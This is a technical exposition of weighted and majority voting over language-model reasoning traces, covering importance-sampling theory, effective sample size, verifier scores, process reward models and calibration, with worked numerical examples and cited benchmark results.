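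A perfect verifier scores correct traces 1 and all others 0, so the target is the prior restricted to correct traces. Each correct trace is 1/p times as likely under the target as under the prior. The log-ratio is therefore log(1/p) for every correct trace, and its average, the KL divergence, is also log(1/p). The required sample size is about exp(log(1/p)) = 1/p. With p = 0.01 this is 100 traces, the number that gave a coverage of 63%. The two criteria agree exactly in this case, because the right answer has all the weight as soon as one correct trace appears.

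In the running example with answers A, B and C, the KL divergence between the correctness posterior and the prior is only 0.17 nats, and exp(0.17) is about 1.2. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude at which weighting starts to work, and sampling noise makes one or two traces too few to choose an answer. Each trace adds 0.093 more to A's total than to B's on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. For the expected gap to be twice its standard deviation, so that A beats B about 98% of the time, one needs roughly (2 × 0.48/0.093)², or 107 traces.

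Because V(z) is at most 1, exp(KL) is at most 1/Z, where Z is the average score. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a small sample will contain a correct trace. Take a question with p = 0.01 and a lenient verifier that scores correct traces 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.11 nats, so the sample size given by the theorem is barely more than one trace. Yet 37% of samples of 100 traces contain no correct trace. The estimate converges quickly because the posterior, which gives correct traces only 8% of its mass, is close to the prior.

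Another theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis covers this case. The number of traces needed to estimate one answer's total with a small relative error depends on the KL divergence between the prior and the posterior restricted to traces that end in that answer. If those traces all have the same score, the score cancels and the required number of traces is about 1/m(a|x), which is 100 here. A better verifier therefore gives a rare correct answer more weight once it is sampled, without making it more likely to be sampled.

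Estimating Z is harder still. Block and Shetty (2026) prove in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* that, in general, drawing approximate samples from a target takes fewer proposals than estimating its normalising constant. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.01, finding one correct trace with 90% probability takes about 230 draws, whereas estimating p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 9,900. Voting depends only on which total is largest, so it doesn't require an estimate of Z.

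### Effective sample size

After drawing and scoring the traces, one can ask how much the uneven weights have cost. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ_i V(z_i))² / Σ_i V(z_i)²

The effective sample size is N if all the weights are equal. It is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest combined. With a perfect verifier, it is the number of correct traces in the sample.

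For large N, the expected ratio of ESS to N approaches Z² divided by the average of V². In the running example, Z is 0.427 and the average of V² is 0.248, so the ratio is 73%, and 40 traces have an ESS of about 29. The sample of 40 used earlier, with 12 traces for A, 20 for B and 8 for C, has an ESS of 29.3.

This is interpreted to mean that 40 weighted traces are about as informative as 29 drawn directly from the posterior. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed the derivation behind this interpretation and found so many approximations that they doubt the formula is even a reasonable estimate. One of their objections is that the formula gives the same value whatever is being estimated. In the running example, comparing the variances directly shows that 40 weighted traces are as informative as about 33 posterior draws for estimating A's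 share, 37 for B's and 71 for C's. The formula can never give a value above N, which is 40 here, but the figure for C is higher because the model writes C traces more often than they occur under the posterior, which makes C's share easier to estimate.

The effective sample size can't go below 1, and it depends only on the weights, so if a sampler returned the same trace 40 times, the effective sample size would be 40.

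A more serious problem for hard questions is that the formula doesn't account for traces missing from the sample. Suppose one trace in 1,000 is correct and scores 0.99, while every wrong trace scores 0.001. Correct traces have half of the posterior probability. But in 96% of samples of 40 traces, no correct trace appears, so all the weights are equal and the formula gives an effective size of 40. The effective size calculated from the true distribution would be 0.16.

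Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample for their own diagnostic, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, averaged over repeated samples. They suggest regarding the sample as large enough when this falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They expect it to work in many natural cases, and it is more dependable than an estimate of the variance from the sampled weights, which can be small long before the method has converged. A low effective sample size is good evidence of trouble, but a high one only means that the traces in hand have similar scores. (Bay and Yearick's "effective number of samples" is a different quantity, which describes how precisely correlated attempts measure accuracy.)

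### When the traces don't come from the prior

All these calculations assume that the program samples from p(z|x), but most systems change the sampler, often by lowering the temperature. Top-p truncation keeps only the most likely tokens at each position, just enough for their total probability to reach a threshold such as 0.95. Some systems also vary the prompt between traces, for example with different worked examples.

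With an altered sampler q(z|x), the exact weight is p(z|x)V(z)/q(z|x), but people usually add up V(z) alone. The totals then reflect q instead of the prior, and this can change which answer wins. In the running example, suppose a lower temperature changed the marginals of A, B and C from 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 but left the average scores unchanged. B would then win with a total of 0.221, against 0.160 for A.

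Dropping the ratio is easier to defend when the prompts vary, because one can treat the prompt as another latent variable and sum over it too. If each prompt contributes the same number of traces, the estimate is for the average of the prompts' distributions and needs no correction.

Weights can't correct for truncation, because the sampler never produces a trace that contains a removed token. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at each position, the chance that a 1,000-token trace from the unmodified model contains no removed token is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. At that length, nearly all of the prior probability is on traces that the truncated sampler can't produce.

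Even when the ratio exists, it is usually too unstable to use. The probability of a trace is a product over its tokens, so p(z|x)/q(z|x) is a product of per-token ratios, and small differences compound. Heap, Leech and Aitchison (2023) argue in *Massively Parallel Reweighted Wake-Sleep* that the KL divergence should grow in proportion to the number of latent variables, so the number of samples required grows exponentially. If the variables are tokens and the divergence is just 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token trace has a divergence of 10 nats and needs about 22,000 samples. An 8,000-token trace needs about 5 × 10^34. Heap and colleagues avoid the problem by recombining samples of separate variables. This is efficient only if each variable depends on just a few others, so it doesn't help with a language model.

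The ratio also favours short traces. Its average under q is exactly 1 (if q can produce every trace that p can), but most of that average comes from a few very large values, and a typical value is far below 1. If the logarithm of the ratio averages −0.01 per token, a typical 500-token trace has a ratio of e^−5 and a typical 1,000-token trace has e^−10, so the shorter one gets about 150 times the weight because of its length alone. Dropping the ratio changes the target, but for long traces this generally causes less error than keeping it, which can let one or two traces determine the result.

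### Training a sampler

One can train a sampler to produce better traces than those drawn from the model's own distribution. Phan and colleagues tried this with reweighted wake-sleep in 2023, before they settled on TRICE. During training, a second model, the guide, sees the question and the known answer and proposes traces. The method weights each trace that reaches the answer by p(z|x)/q(z|x,a), where q is the guide's distribution, and adjusts both models to make the heavily weighted traces more likely.

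The preference for short traces then reinforced itself, because shorter traces got higher weights and both models learned to write shorter ones. Some runs ended with traces of zero length. Phan and colleagues could sometimes prevent this with careful initialisation and tuning of the learning rate, but then the guide learned to copy the prior until the end of the trace and insert the known answer, whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, the guide's average KL divergence from the prior was 0.61 nats up to the start of the final-answer section and 42.5 nats from there on, so a typical ending was about 3 × 10^18 times as probable under the guide as under the prior.

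In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a sampler to produce reasoning traces for questions about images. It sees the image and question but not the answer, so it can't copy the answer into the trace. They started from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and used an objective from generative flow networks, which train a model to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward. The reward is the joint likelihood of the trace and the known answer, so the ideal sampler would draw traces from the posterior given that answer. To save computation, they calculated the reward only every eight tokens and interpolated the rest. They also discarded traces that fell too far short of a reference trace written by a stronger model, because unrestricted exploration led to meaningless text with a high likelihood.

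At test time, the sampler writes N traces and a separate model answers from each. The program divides the likelihood of each trace and answer by their length, averages the results, and returns the answer with the highest value. Sun and colleagues' formula doesn't divide by the sampler's probability q(z|x), so a trace's probability counts twice, much as in the probability-weighted vote that did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests. This makes the value better suited to heuristic ranking than to estimating the marginal likelihood, as Sun and colleagues describe it.

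The table compares it with best-of-N, which here means keeping the answer with the highest length-normalised log-likelihood, without an external reward model. Both methods used the trained sampler, and each figure is the better result from N = 5 and N = 10.

| Benchmark | 3B, best-of-N | 3B, marginal estimate | 7B, best-of-N | 7B, marginal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 21.2 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 39.7 |
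| MathVista | 57.1 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 68.4 |
| MMMU | 44.7 | 48.8 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| MMVet | 67.1 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 74.2 |

(Sun and colleagues' main results give 43.3 instead of 39.7 for the 7B model on MathVerse.) The gaps are large partly because the baseline is weak. The 3B model scored 33.3 on MathVerse after ordinary fine-tuning but only 21.2 with best-of-N, so picking a single answer by likelihood lowered accuracy. The comparison also leaves out majority voting. When Sun and colleagues applied their ranking to traces from the ordinary fine-tuned models, with N = 5, it added between 0.2 and 1.9 points on three of these benchmarks. Using the trained sampler gave the 7B model a further 4.0 points on MathVista and 3.3 on MMMU, so better traces seem to have helped more than the ranking formula.

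### Drawing more diverse traces for hard problems

When p is very small, independent sampling starts from scratch each time and often repeats the same mistakes. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) proposes DART, which starts from a failed trace instead. The model splits the trace into steps, and the program looks for steps, especially early ones, where the model was uncertain. The program then prompts the model to replace such a step with a different approach, gives it the correct answer as guidance, and has it complete the trace from there by always taking the most likely token.

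DART was tested with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,200 problems from DeepMath-103K, all of which the model had failed when it always chose the most likely token. With about eight traces per problem, DART reached the right answer at least once on 48% of the problems, compared with 35% for independent sampling. DART used an estimated 39% more computation per problem, so the two methods used nearly the same amount per solved problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, DART also solved some problems that 1,024 independent traces had missed.

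Aichberger and colleagues state that DART traces are not independent samples from the original model. They collect correct traces as training data, for which one success per problem is enough. The dependence is a serious problem for a weighted vote, because the number of DART traces behind an answer depends on how many steps the program replaced and how many alternatives it requested, and is a poor guide to the answer's marginal probability. Correcting for this would require the probability that the whole procedure produces a given trace, which is impractical to compute. Such traces suit a verifier that can recognise one correct trace among many wrong ones.

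The full form of DART also can't answer new questions, because it needs the correct answer. On MATH-500 it solved 170 of the problems the model had first failed, compared with 148 when the program resampled the chosen steps at temperature 1 and completed the traces in the same way. Asking for a different approach without using the correct answer solved 158, so a little under half of the advantage over resampling would remain at test time.

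## Where the correctness weight comes from

V(z) is meant to be the probability that trace z is correct. In practice, people weight votes by whatever score they have, and many of these scores measure something else, such as how typical the wording of a trace is or how much a reader would like it.

### The model's own likelihood

The score that takes the least extra compute is the probability the model gave to the trace, because the model already computes each token's probability as it generates the trace. The score can be the product of these probabilities, p(z|x), or their geometric mean, which removes the effect of length.

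Weighting each sampled trace by the product makes the vote target p(z|x)² instead of p(z|x). In the egg problem with four possible traces, this raises the vote share of $14, the answer from the most likely trace, from 40% to 56%, and lowers the share of $18 from 45% to 36%.

When Wang and colleagues tested likelihood weights with PaLM-540B, they also tried averaging each answer's weights instead of adding them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and SVAMP, both sets of word problems.

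| Rule | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| One trace, always taking the likeliest token | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| Average of raw probabilities | 56.3 | 73.0 |
| Average of length-normalised probabilities | 22.1 | 40.5 |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| Sum of length-normalised probabilities | 74.1 | 86.8 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 86.6 |

Weighting by raw probabilities does about as well as using a single trace because small differences per token compound until one trace outweighs all the others. Normalised probabilities are nearly equal, so adding them up amounts to counting votes. Averaging them discards the count and makes the result depend on tiny differences, so an answer that appeared once can easily win. Wang and colleagues took the near-equality as a sign that the model's probabilities don't distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions.

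Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, found the same problem with Qwen3-1.7B, using 100 traces per MATH-500 question. One of their scores is the likelihood raised to the fourth power, so the vote targets roughly the fifth power of the prior. A single trace could then dominate the vote, and accuracy collapsed for the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. They report similar instability for the geometric mean, which is harder to explain because its range is much narrower.

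Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, use a few solved examples to try to make the likelihood more reliable on unfamiliar subjects. They take the average log-probability of a response when the examples precede it, and subtract the amount by which the response raises the log-probability of a known solution to the most similar example. By Bayes' rule, an exact calculation with consistent probabilities would return the likelihood without the examples, so any gain must come from the model's inconsistencies and the shortcuts in the calculation. Choosing among five GPT-4o responses per question by this score averaged 71.5% over seven benchmarks, against 68.4% for a random choice and 69.6% for self-certainty. The score can be negative, so although it can rank responses, it can't directly weight a vote.

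### The model's opinion of its own answer

One can also ask the model whether its answer is right. The model receives the question, the finished trace and a short follow-up prompt, and the output is either a number it writes or the probability it gives to a favourable verdict.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* compared several such scores on nine models and four benchmarks. The best was P(True), which asks the model for a verdict of 0 or 1 and uses the probability of the token 1. With ten traces per question, a vote weighted by P(True) was as accurate as a plain vote with 18.6 traces on average. The equivalent number was 14.4 for a written score from 0 to 100 and 11.1 for a written 0 or 1. When both votes used ten traces, weighting by P(True) gave a modest 1.1% improvement in accuracy relative to the plain vote.

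These votes weight each trace by exp(c/T), where c is its confidence and T is a temperature fitted to held-out questions. They don't use c itself because P(True) tends to give similar values to all the traces. With T = 0.05, for example, a trace with confidence 0.95 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.90, instead of 1.06 times. Without this rescaling, ten traces weighted by P(True) were worth 14.8 instead of 18.6. The fitted weights work better, but they are no longer the model's estimates of the probability that a trace is correct.

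Cheng and colleagues' version, self-verification, compares the probabilities of a tick and a cross as the next token. It was the most reliable vote weight of the four scores they tried. They describe it in one place as the tick's share of the two probabilities' total, but define it in another as the ratio of tick to cross, or the odds. Both rank the traces in the same order but give them very different weights. When the tick's share rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the weight rises by 10% under the first definition and elevenfold under the second. Only the share can be a correctness weight in the sense used in the derivation. Cheng and colleagues also inserted a countdown from 50 to 1 before the verdict to give the model more computation. This made the top-ranked trace correct more often but barely changed the weighted vote.

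Even coarse confidence ratings can help. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano answered each question from eight classification tasks 16 times and rated its confidence either in words, which were converted to weights of 3, 2 and 1, or as a number from 0 to 10. Both weighted votes beat the plain vote, and the numeric ratings worked best. The paper presents this as evidence that the ratings carry some ordinal information, and explicitly not as evidence of calibration. The plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

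With all these methods, a model that made a mistake because it learned something false will often approve the mistake when it checks.

### Confidence in each token

DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, needs no follow-up prompt. It uses the probabilities of the k likeliest candidates for each token, including those the model didn't pick:

C = −(1/k) Σ_j log P(j)

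When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, which makes C large. With k = 20, C is 3.0 if all 20 candidates have a probability of 0.05, and 7.2 if one has 0.99 and the rest share the remainder equally. DeepConf averages C over the whole trace, the last 2,048 tokens, or a sliding window. With a sliding window, it uses either the lowest window average or the mean of the lowest tenth.

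The result isn't a probability, and with k = 20 it is always at least log 20, or about 3.0, so even a hopeless trace gets a substantial vote. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that such weights have little effect. Across three models and up to five benchmarks, a plain vote over 512 traces and a vote weighted by average confidence never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The gains came from discarding traces. When only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens could vote, DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT. Outside mathematics, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested DeepConf on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites. The best DeepConf variant scored 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for majority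 voting.

The sliding-window score may mostly measure length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to sample 16 traces for each of 500 problems. When one correct and one incorrect trace of the same MATH-500 problem were compared, the correct trace had the higher lowest-window score 58.5% of the time and was the shorter one 71.5% of the time. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length predicts, the correct trace scored higher only 48.6% of the time, no better than chance.

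Longer traces tend to have a lower minimum confidence because token confidence drifts slowly and has more opportunities to drift low. When Mallappa extended the portion of a trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of the lowest window fell by 0.74 on average. After shuffling the same tokens, which removes the drift, it fell by only 0.15. The comparison on MATH-500 rests on 31 problems that had both correct and incorrect answers, and 44% of the answered traces were shorter than one window. Fu and colleagues tested larger models on harder problems, so their filtering gains may have another source, but any confidence score should still have to outperform trace length as a baseline.

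### Training a verifier

A trained verifier learns from traces with known outcomes. An outcome verifier takes the question and a finished trace and returns a number s between 0 and 1. During training, it usually incurs a cross-entropy loss of −log s if the trace is correct and −log(1 − s) if it isn't. Take a group of traces that the verifier can't tell apart, of which a fraction v are correct. Its average loss on them is

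−v log s − (1 − v) log(1 − s)

and this is smallest at s = v. A verifier that reached the minimum would therefore be calibrated, at least for traces like those in its training data.

Such a verifier can be very small if it has access to the generating model's internal activations. In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), a two-layer network trained on 10,000 automatically checked traces scores each new trace from these activations. With 64 traces per problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using the scores as vote weights raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2025 and from 65.0% to 71.7% on HMMT 2025. These weights also did better than those from a separate 7-billion-parameter step verifier. However, the method works only for models whose activations one can read.

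Many reward models learn from comparisons instead. The Bradley–Terry model gives each trace a score r and sets the probability that the first of two traces is the better one to

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

Only the difference between the scores enters the loss, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Suppose that "better" means correct, that exactly one of the two traces is correct, and that the traces' correctness probabilities V₁ and V₂ are independent. The probability that the first is the correct one is then

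V₁(1 − V₂) / [V₁(1 − V₂) + V₂(1 − V₁)]

which is σ(r₁ − r₂) if each r is log[V/(1 − V)] plus some constant b. If all comparisons are between traces of the same question, b can be different for every question, and training has no way to determine it.

The unknown constant can change the result of a vote. In the running example, the A traces have V = 0.80 and most of the B traces have V = 0.28. If b is 3 and a program applies σ to r to get a weight between 0 and 1, these values become 0.99 and 0.89. The order is unchanged, but A's total is 0.296 and B's is 0.444, so the wrong answer wins. Using e^r as the weight makes b cancel, but it weights each trace by its odds of being correct rather than its probability. If the comparisons came from people's preferences, even the differences between scores partly reflect taste. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification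 Gap with Weak Verifiers*, mention a learned preference for longer responses as a known bias.

### From step scores to one trace score

A process reward model returns a score for every step, but a vote needs a single number per trace. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) defined this number as the probability that every step is correct and computed it as the product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, this calculation follows from the product rule.

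The product gets smaller as a trace gets longer. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that with a constant error rate per step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. If the error rate is 2%, a 10-step trace is free of errors 82% of the time and a 50-step trace 36%. That penalty is right if longer traces do contain more errors. But if the verifier is merely cautious and never scores a step above 0.98, a sound 50-step trace gets less than half the weight of a sound 10-step trace.

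The table applies five rules to three invented traces.

| Trace | Product | Minimum | Last step | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, all at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 steps, all at 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 steps, the fifth at 0.30, the rest at 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The minimum of the step scores is low if any step scores badly, and it doesn't penalise length as such. It is an upper limit on the probability that every step is correct, since a trace can't be more reliable than its weakest step. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean to rerank solutions to questions about images. The geometric mean is the product of the step scores with the effect of length removed, and one bad step in ten barely lowers it.

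The appropriate rule depends on what a step score means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the same name for models that estimate whether a step is correct and models that estimate whether the trace will eventually reach the right answer. Developers often train the second kind by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model completes each unfinished trace many times and they record how often it succeeds. Each score then estimates the whole trace's chance of success, so multiplying the scores gives too low a number. If that chance stays at 0.8 through ten steps, the product is about 0.11 instead of 0.8.

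*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes this argument for using the last score with such verifiers. In its experiments, the last score did much better than the product or the minimum for verifiers trained by Monte Carlo estimation, but worse for those trained on step labels from people or language-model judges. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already found that the last score was weak for a verifier trained on human labels and much better for ones trained on outcomes. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) used the minimum for a step verifier and the last score for one that works more like a forecast.

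In practice, the rule for combining step scores varies. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for verifiers trained to classify steps as right or wrong, including one trained by Monte Carlo estimation, and the minimum for verifiers that output an arbitrary real number. Most of these comparisons of scoring rules concern reranking, where only the order of the traces matters. *SCAN* (2025), however, used the minimum and the last score as vote weights, and found that voting beat picking the trace with the highest minimum.

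### Combining several weak verifiers

Several mediocre verifiers can substitute for a good one if they make different mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, draws on 33 reward models and language-model judges. It converts each score into a vote of 0 or 1, drops the least useful verifiers, and returns the probability that a response is correct given all the votes. If the verifiers' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

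Pr(correct | votes) ∝ Pr(correct) × Π_i Pr(vote_i | correct)

and the same formula with "incorrect" gives the other probability, after which Weaver scales the two to add up to 1.

Weaver needs each verifier's accuracy, which it estimates almost without labels. Independent verifiers agree more often than chance only because they both track whether a response is correct, so the rate at which two verifiers agree depends on how accurate they both are. The 528 pairs among 33 verifiers are more than enough to solve for the accuracies. Weaver also needs the overall share of correct responses, which it gets from labels for 1% of the questions.

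Saad-Falcon and colleagues generated 100 responses per question with Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over four benchmarks, Weaver got 87.7%, majority voting 72.2%, and a single top-ranked reward model 72.7%. An unweighted average of ten reward models got only 69.1%, so estimating the accuracies is important. At least one of the 100 responses was correct for 91.9% of the questions. Weaver returns the response with the highest probability instead of adding up the probabilities of the responses that give each answer, so these results are evidence that it orders responses well. They provide little evidence about whether its probabilities are right.

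The probabilities may be unreliable because verifiers trained on similar data share mistakes. Suppose half of all responses are correct and each verifier is right 80% of the time. Two independent approvals raise the probability that a response is correct to 94%. If the second verifier always copies the first, the true probability remains 80%, but the formula still gives 94%. With ten identical verifiers, it gives 99.9999%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding verifiers and attribute them partly to shared biases on hard questions.

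### Reading all the traces together

The verifiers described so far score each trace separately. Kim and colleagues' Multi-Sequence Verifier scores all N traces jointly, using the model's activations for their final answers and the fraction of traces that agree on each answer. It averages its raw outputs over traces with equivalent answers, so each of those traces gets the same probability of being correct.

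This number depends on the other traces in the sample, so it is no longer the V(z) of the importance-sampling derivation. It is closer to the probability that an answer is right, given everything the model wrote. It already reflects how many traces agree, so summing it over those traces would count the agreement twice. Kim and colleagues instead return the answer with the highest score.

With 64 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the verifier that scores traces together got 58.7% on problems from AMC 12, an American school competition, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scores them separately. A version trained on one trace at a time had no advantage over a simpler network, so the improvement evidently comes from comparing traces. The improvement was consistent only with about 16 or more traces. The verifier also learned to cope with unreliable matching of answers. When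 Kim and colleagues replaced the program that recognises equivalent answers with a coin flip, the verifier's accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, while the accuracy of a vote weighted by separate scores fell from 32.1% to 24.6%.

In their experiments, weighted voting also failed clearly on one problem with 16 traces. A small verifier gave its highest score to the only correct trace, but that trace lost the vote because no other trace reached the same answer. Weighted voting lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter step verifier on all five benchmarks.

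### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, one sorts a large number of labelled traces into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the fraction that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of traces in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |average score in b − fraction correct in b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the verifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to 100 traces, of which 70 are correct, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 20 are correct. Its ECE is 0.15 and its Brier score is 0.21. Changing the scores to 0.7 and 0.2 reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.185. A verifier that gives all 200 traces 0.45, the overall fraction correct, also has an ECE of zero, but it is useless for choosing between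 them. Its higher Brier score, 0.248, reflects this loss.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured the calibration of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open step verifier. They cut traces off at various points, had the original model complete each one several times, and compared the verifier's score with the success rate of the completions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after they retrained the verifier's output layer on data collected this way.

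| Model that wrote the traces | MATH-500, before | after | AIME 2024–25, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

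Nearly all the error was overestimation, and it was generally worse on the harder AIME problems. This is partly because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the trace, and the verifier isn't given that information. The very low error of 0.004 isn't strong evidence of a good verifier, because Llama-3.2-1B solves AIME problems on only 0.4% of attempts, and a verifier could achieve that error by giving every trace a score near zero.

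These figures don't directly measure the error in V(z), because they concern the chance that an unfinished trace will succeed, while a vote needs the probability that a finished trace is correct. They do show that such scores should be checked before being read as probabilities. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also describes step verifiers as often overconfident. For verifiers that already ranked traces reliably, its correction, which learns a full distribution for the chance of success, improved calibration substantially over Park and colleagues' approach.

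Overestimates are especially harmful when a program uses the score as p in the coverage formula to decide how many traces it needs for 99% coverage, because an inflated p makes the number too small. With the original scores, Park and colleagues' program drew about one trace per MATH-500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 47.6% under a fixed budget of 64 traces. With recalibrated scores, the program drew about 41 traces per problem and the model solved 46.2%.

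### Rescaling the scores

The simplest way to recalibrate is to fit a curve from scores to probabilities on labelled traces. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T, so that

new score = σ(log[s/(1 − s)] / T)

and T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5. Logistic rescaling, also called Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also correct scores that are too high across the board. Both choose their constants to minimise the cross-entropy loss.

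Neither changes the order of the traces (provided the multiplier is positive), so reranking returns the same trace as before. A vote can change, because it depends on the relative sizes of the scores. In the running example, setting T = 3 changes 0.80 to 0.61 and 0.28 to 0.42. A's total becomes 0.184 and B's 0.215, so B wins instead of A. If the original scores were calibrated, the rescaling miscalibrates them, but if the rescaled scores are the calibrated ones, the original vote for A was right only by luck.

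A single curve can't correct errors that differ between questions. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and two more flexible methods helped when a verifier overestimated nearly everything, as with weak models, but typically failed on AIME. The retrained output layer did better because it can adjust for the kind of question and the position in the trace.

A verifier that is calibrated across questions may still produce weights that are useless within a single question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A verifier that scores every trace 0.95 on an easy question and 0.05 on a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all the traces for a given question equal weight, so the result is a majority vote.

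The same paper measured how often a correct trace scores higher than an incorrect one for the same question. P(True) ranked the correct trace higher 62.3% of the time, and a written 0-or-1 verdict did so only 52.2% of the time. After temperature scaling, the written verdict had a lower calibration error than P(True), 0.005 against 0.030, but it was the least useful of the four scores as a vote weight.

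## Majority voting as the case of equal weights

With equal weights, weighted voting is majority voting, and the vote shares estimate the answer marginal m(a|x). Given enough traces, the vote therefore returns the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### The limit of a vote

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves two theorems about accuracy on a fixed set of questions. As N grows, the accuracy of majority voting tends to the fraction of questions on which the correct answer has the largest marginal m(a|x), and the accuracy of weighted voting tends to the fraction on which it has the largest weighted mass W(a). Both limits hold with probability one, and the expected accuracy differs from its limit by at most a constant times c^−N, for some c greater than 1.

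The second proof is the first with W(a) in place of m(a|x), and it doesn't need a calibrated verifier. Both proofs need each question to have a single leading answer, because a vote between two exactly tied answers never settles on one. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states this condition in its version of the result.

Wu and colleagues add, informally, that weighted voting has the higher limit as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. That isn't quite enough. Suppose the correct answer has a marginal of 0.40 and an average score of 0.5, and two wrong answers have marginals of 0.35 and 0.25 and average scores of 0.7 and 0.1. Wrong traces score 0.45 on average, so the reward model is better than random. But the correct answer's mass is 0.20 and the first wrong answer's is 0.245, so weighted voting gets the question wrong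 while majority voting gets it right. A safer condition is that, on each question, the correct answer's traces have a higher average score than those of each wrong answer.

Even with exact scores, weighted voting can fail to select the best answer if that answer is rare. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, weighted voting still has a constant loss with many samples, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. The theorem's condition compares the weights for rewards of 1 and 1/2. For instance, if the best answer has a marginal of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and a mediocre one has a marginal of 0.99 and a reward of 1/2, the mediocre answer wins with a mass of 0.495 against 0.01. This failure requires intermediate rewards, because wrong answers have no mass when exact scores are always 0 or 1.

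A high limit also doesn't guarantee good results at a practical N. Wu and colleagues compared the 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, on MATH-500. With equal computation, the smaller model did better until it had produced about 128 solutions per problem, when its accuracy levelled off enough for the larger model to overtake it.

### How fast the vote settles

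Take the two most probable answers and let D be the gap between their marginals. Each new trace changes the leader's margin in votes by +1, −1 or 0, and by D on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

Pr(the trailing answer ties or wins) ≤ exp(−N D²/2)

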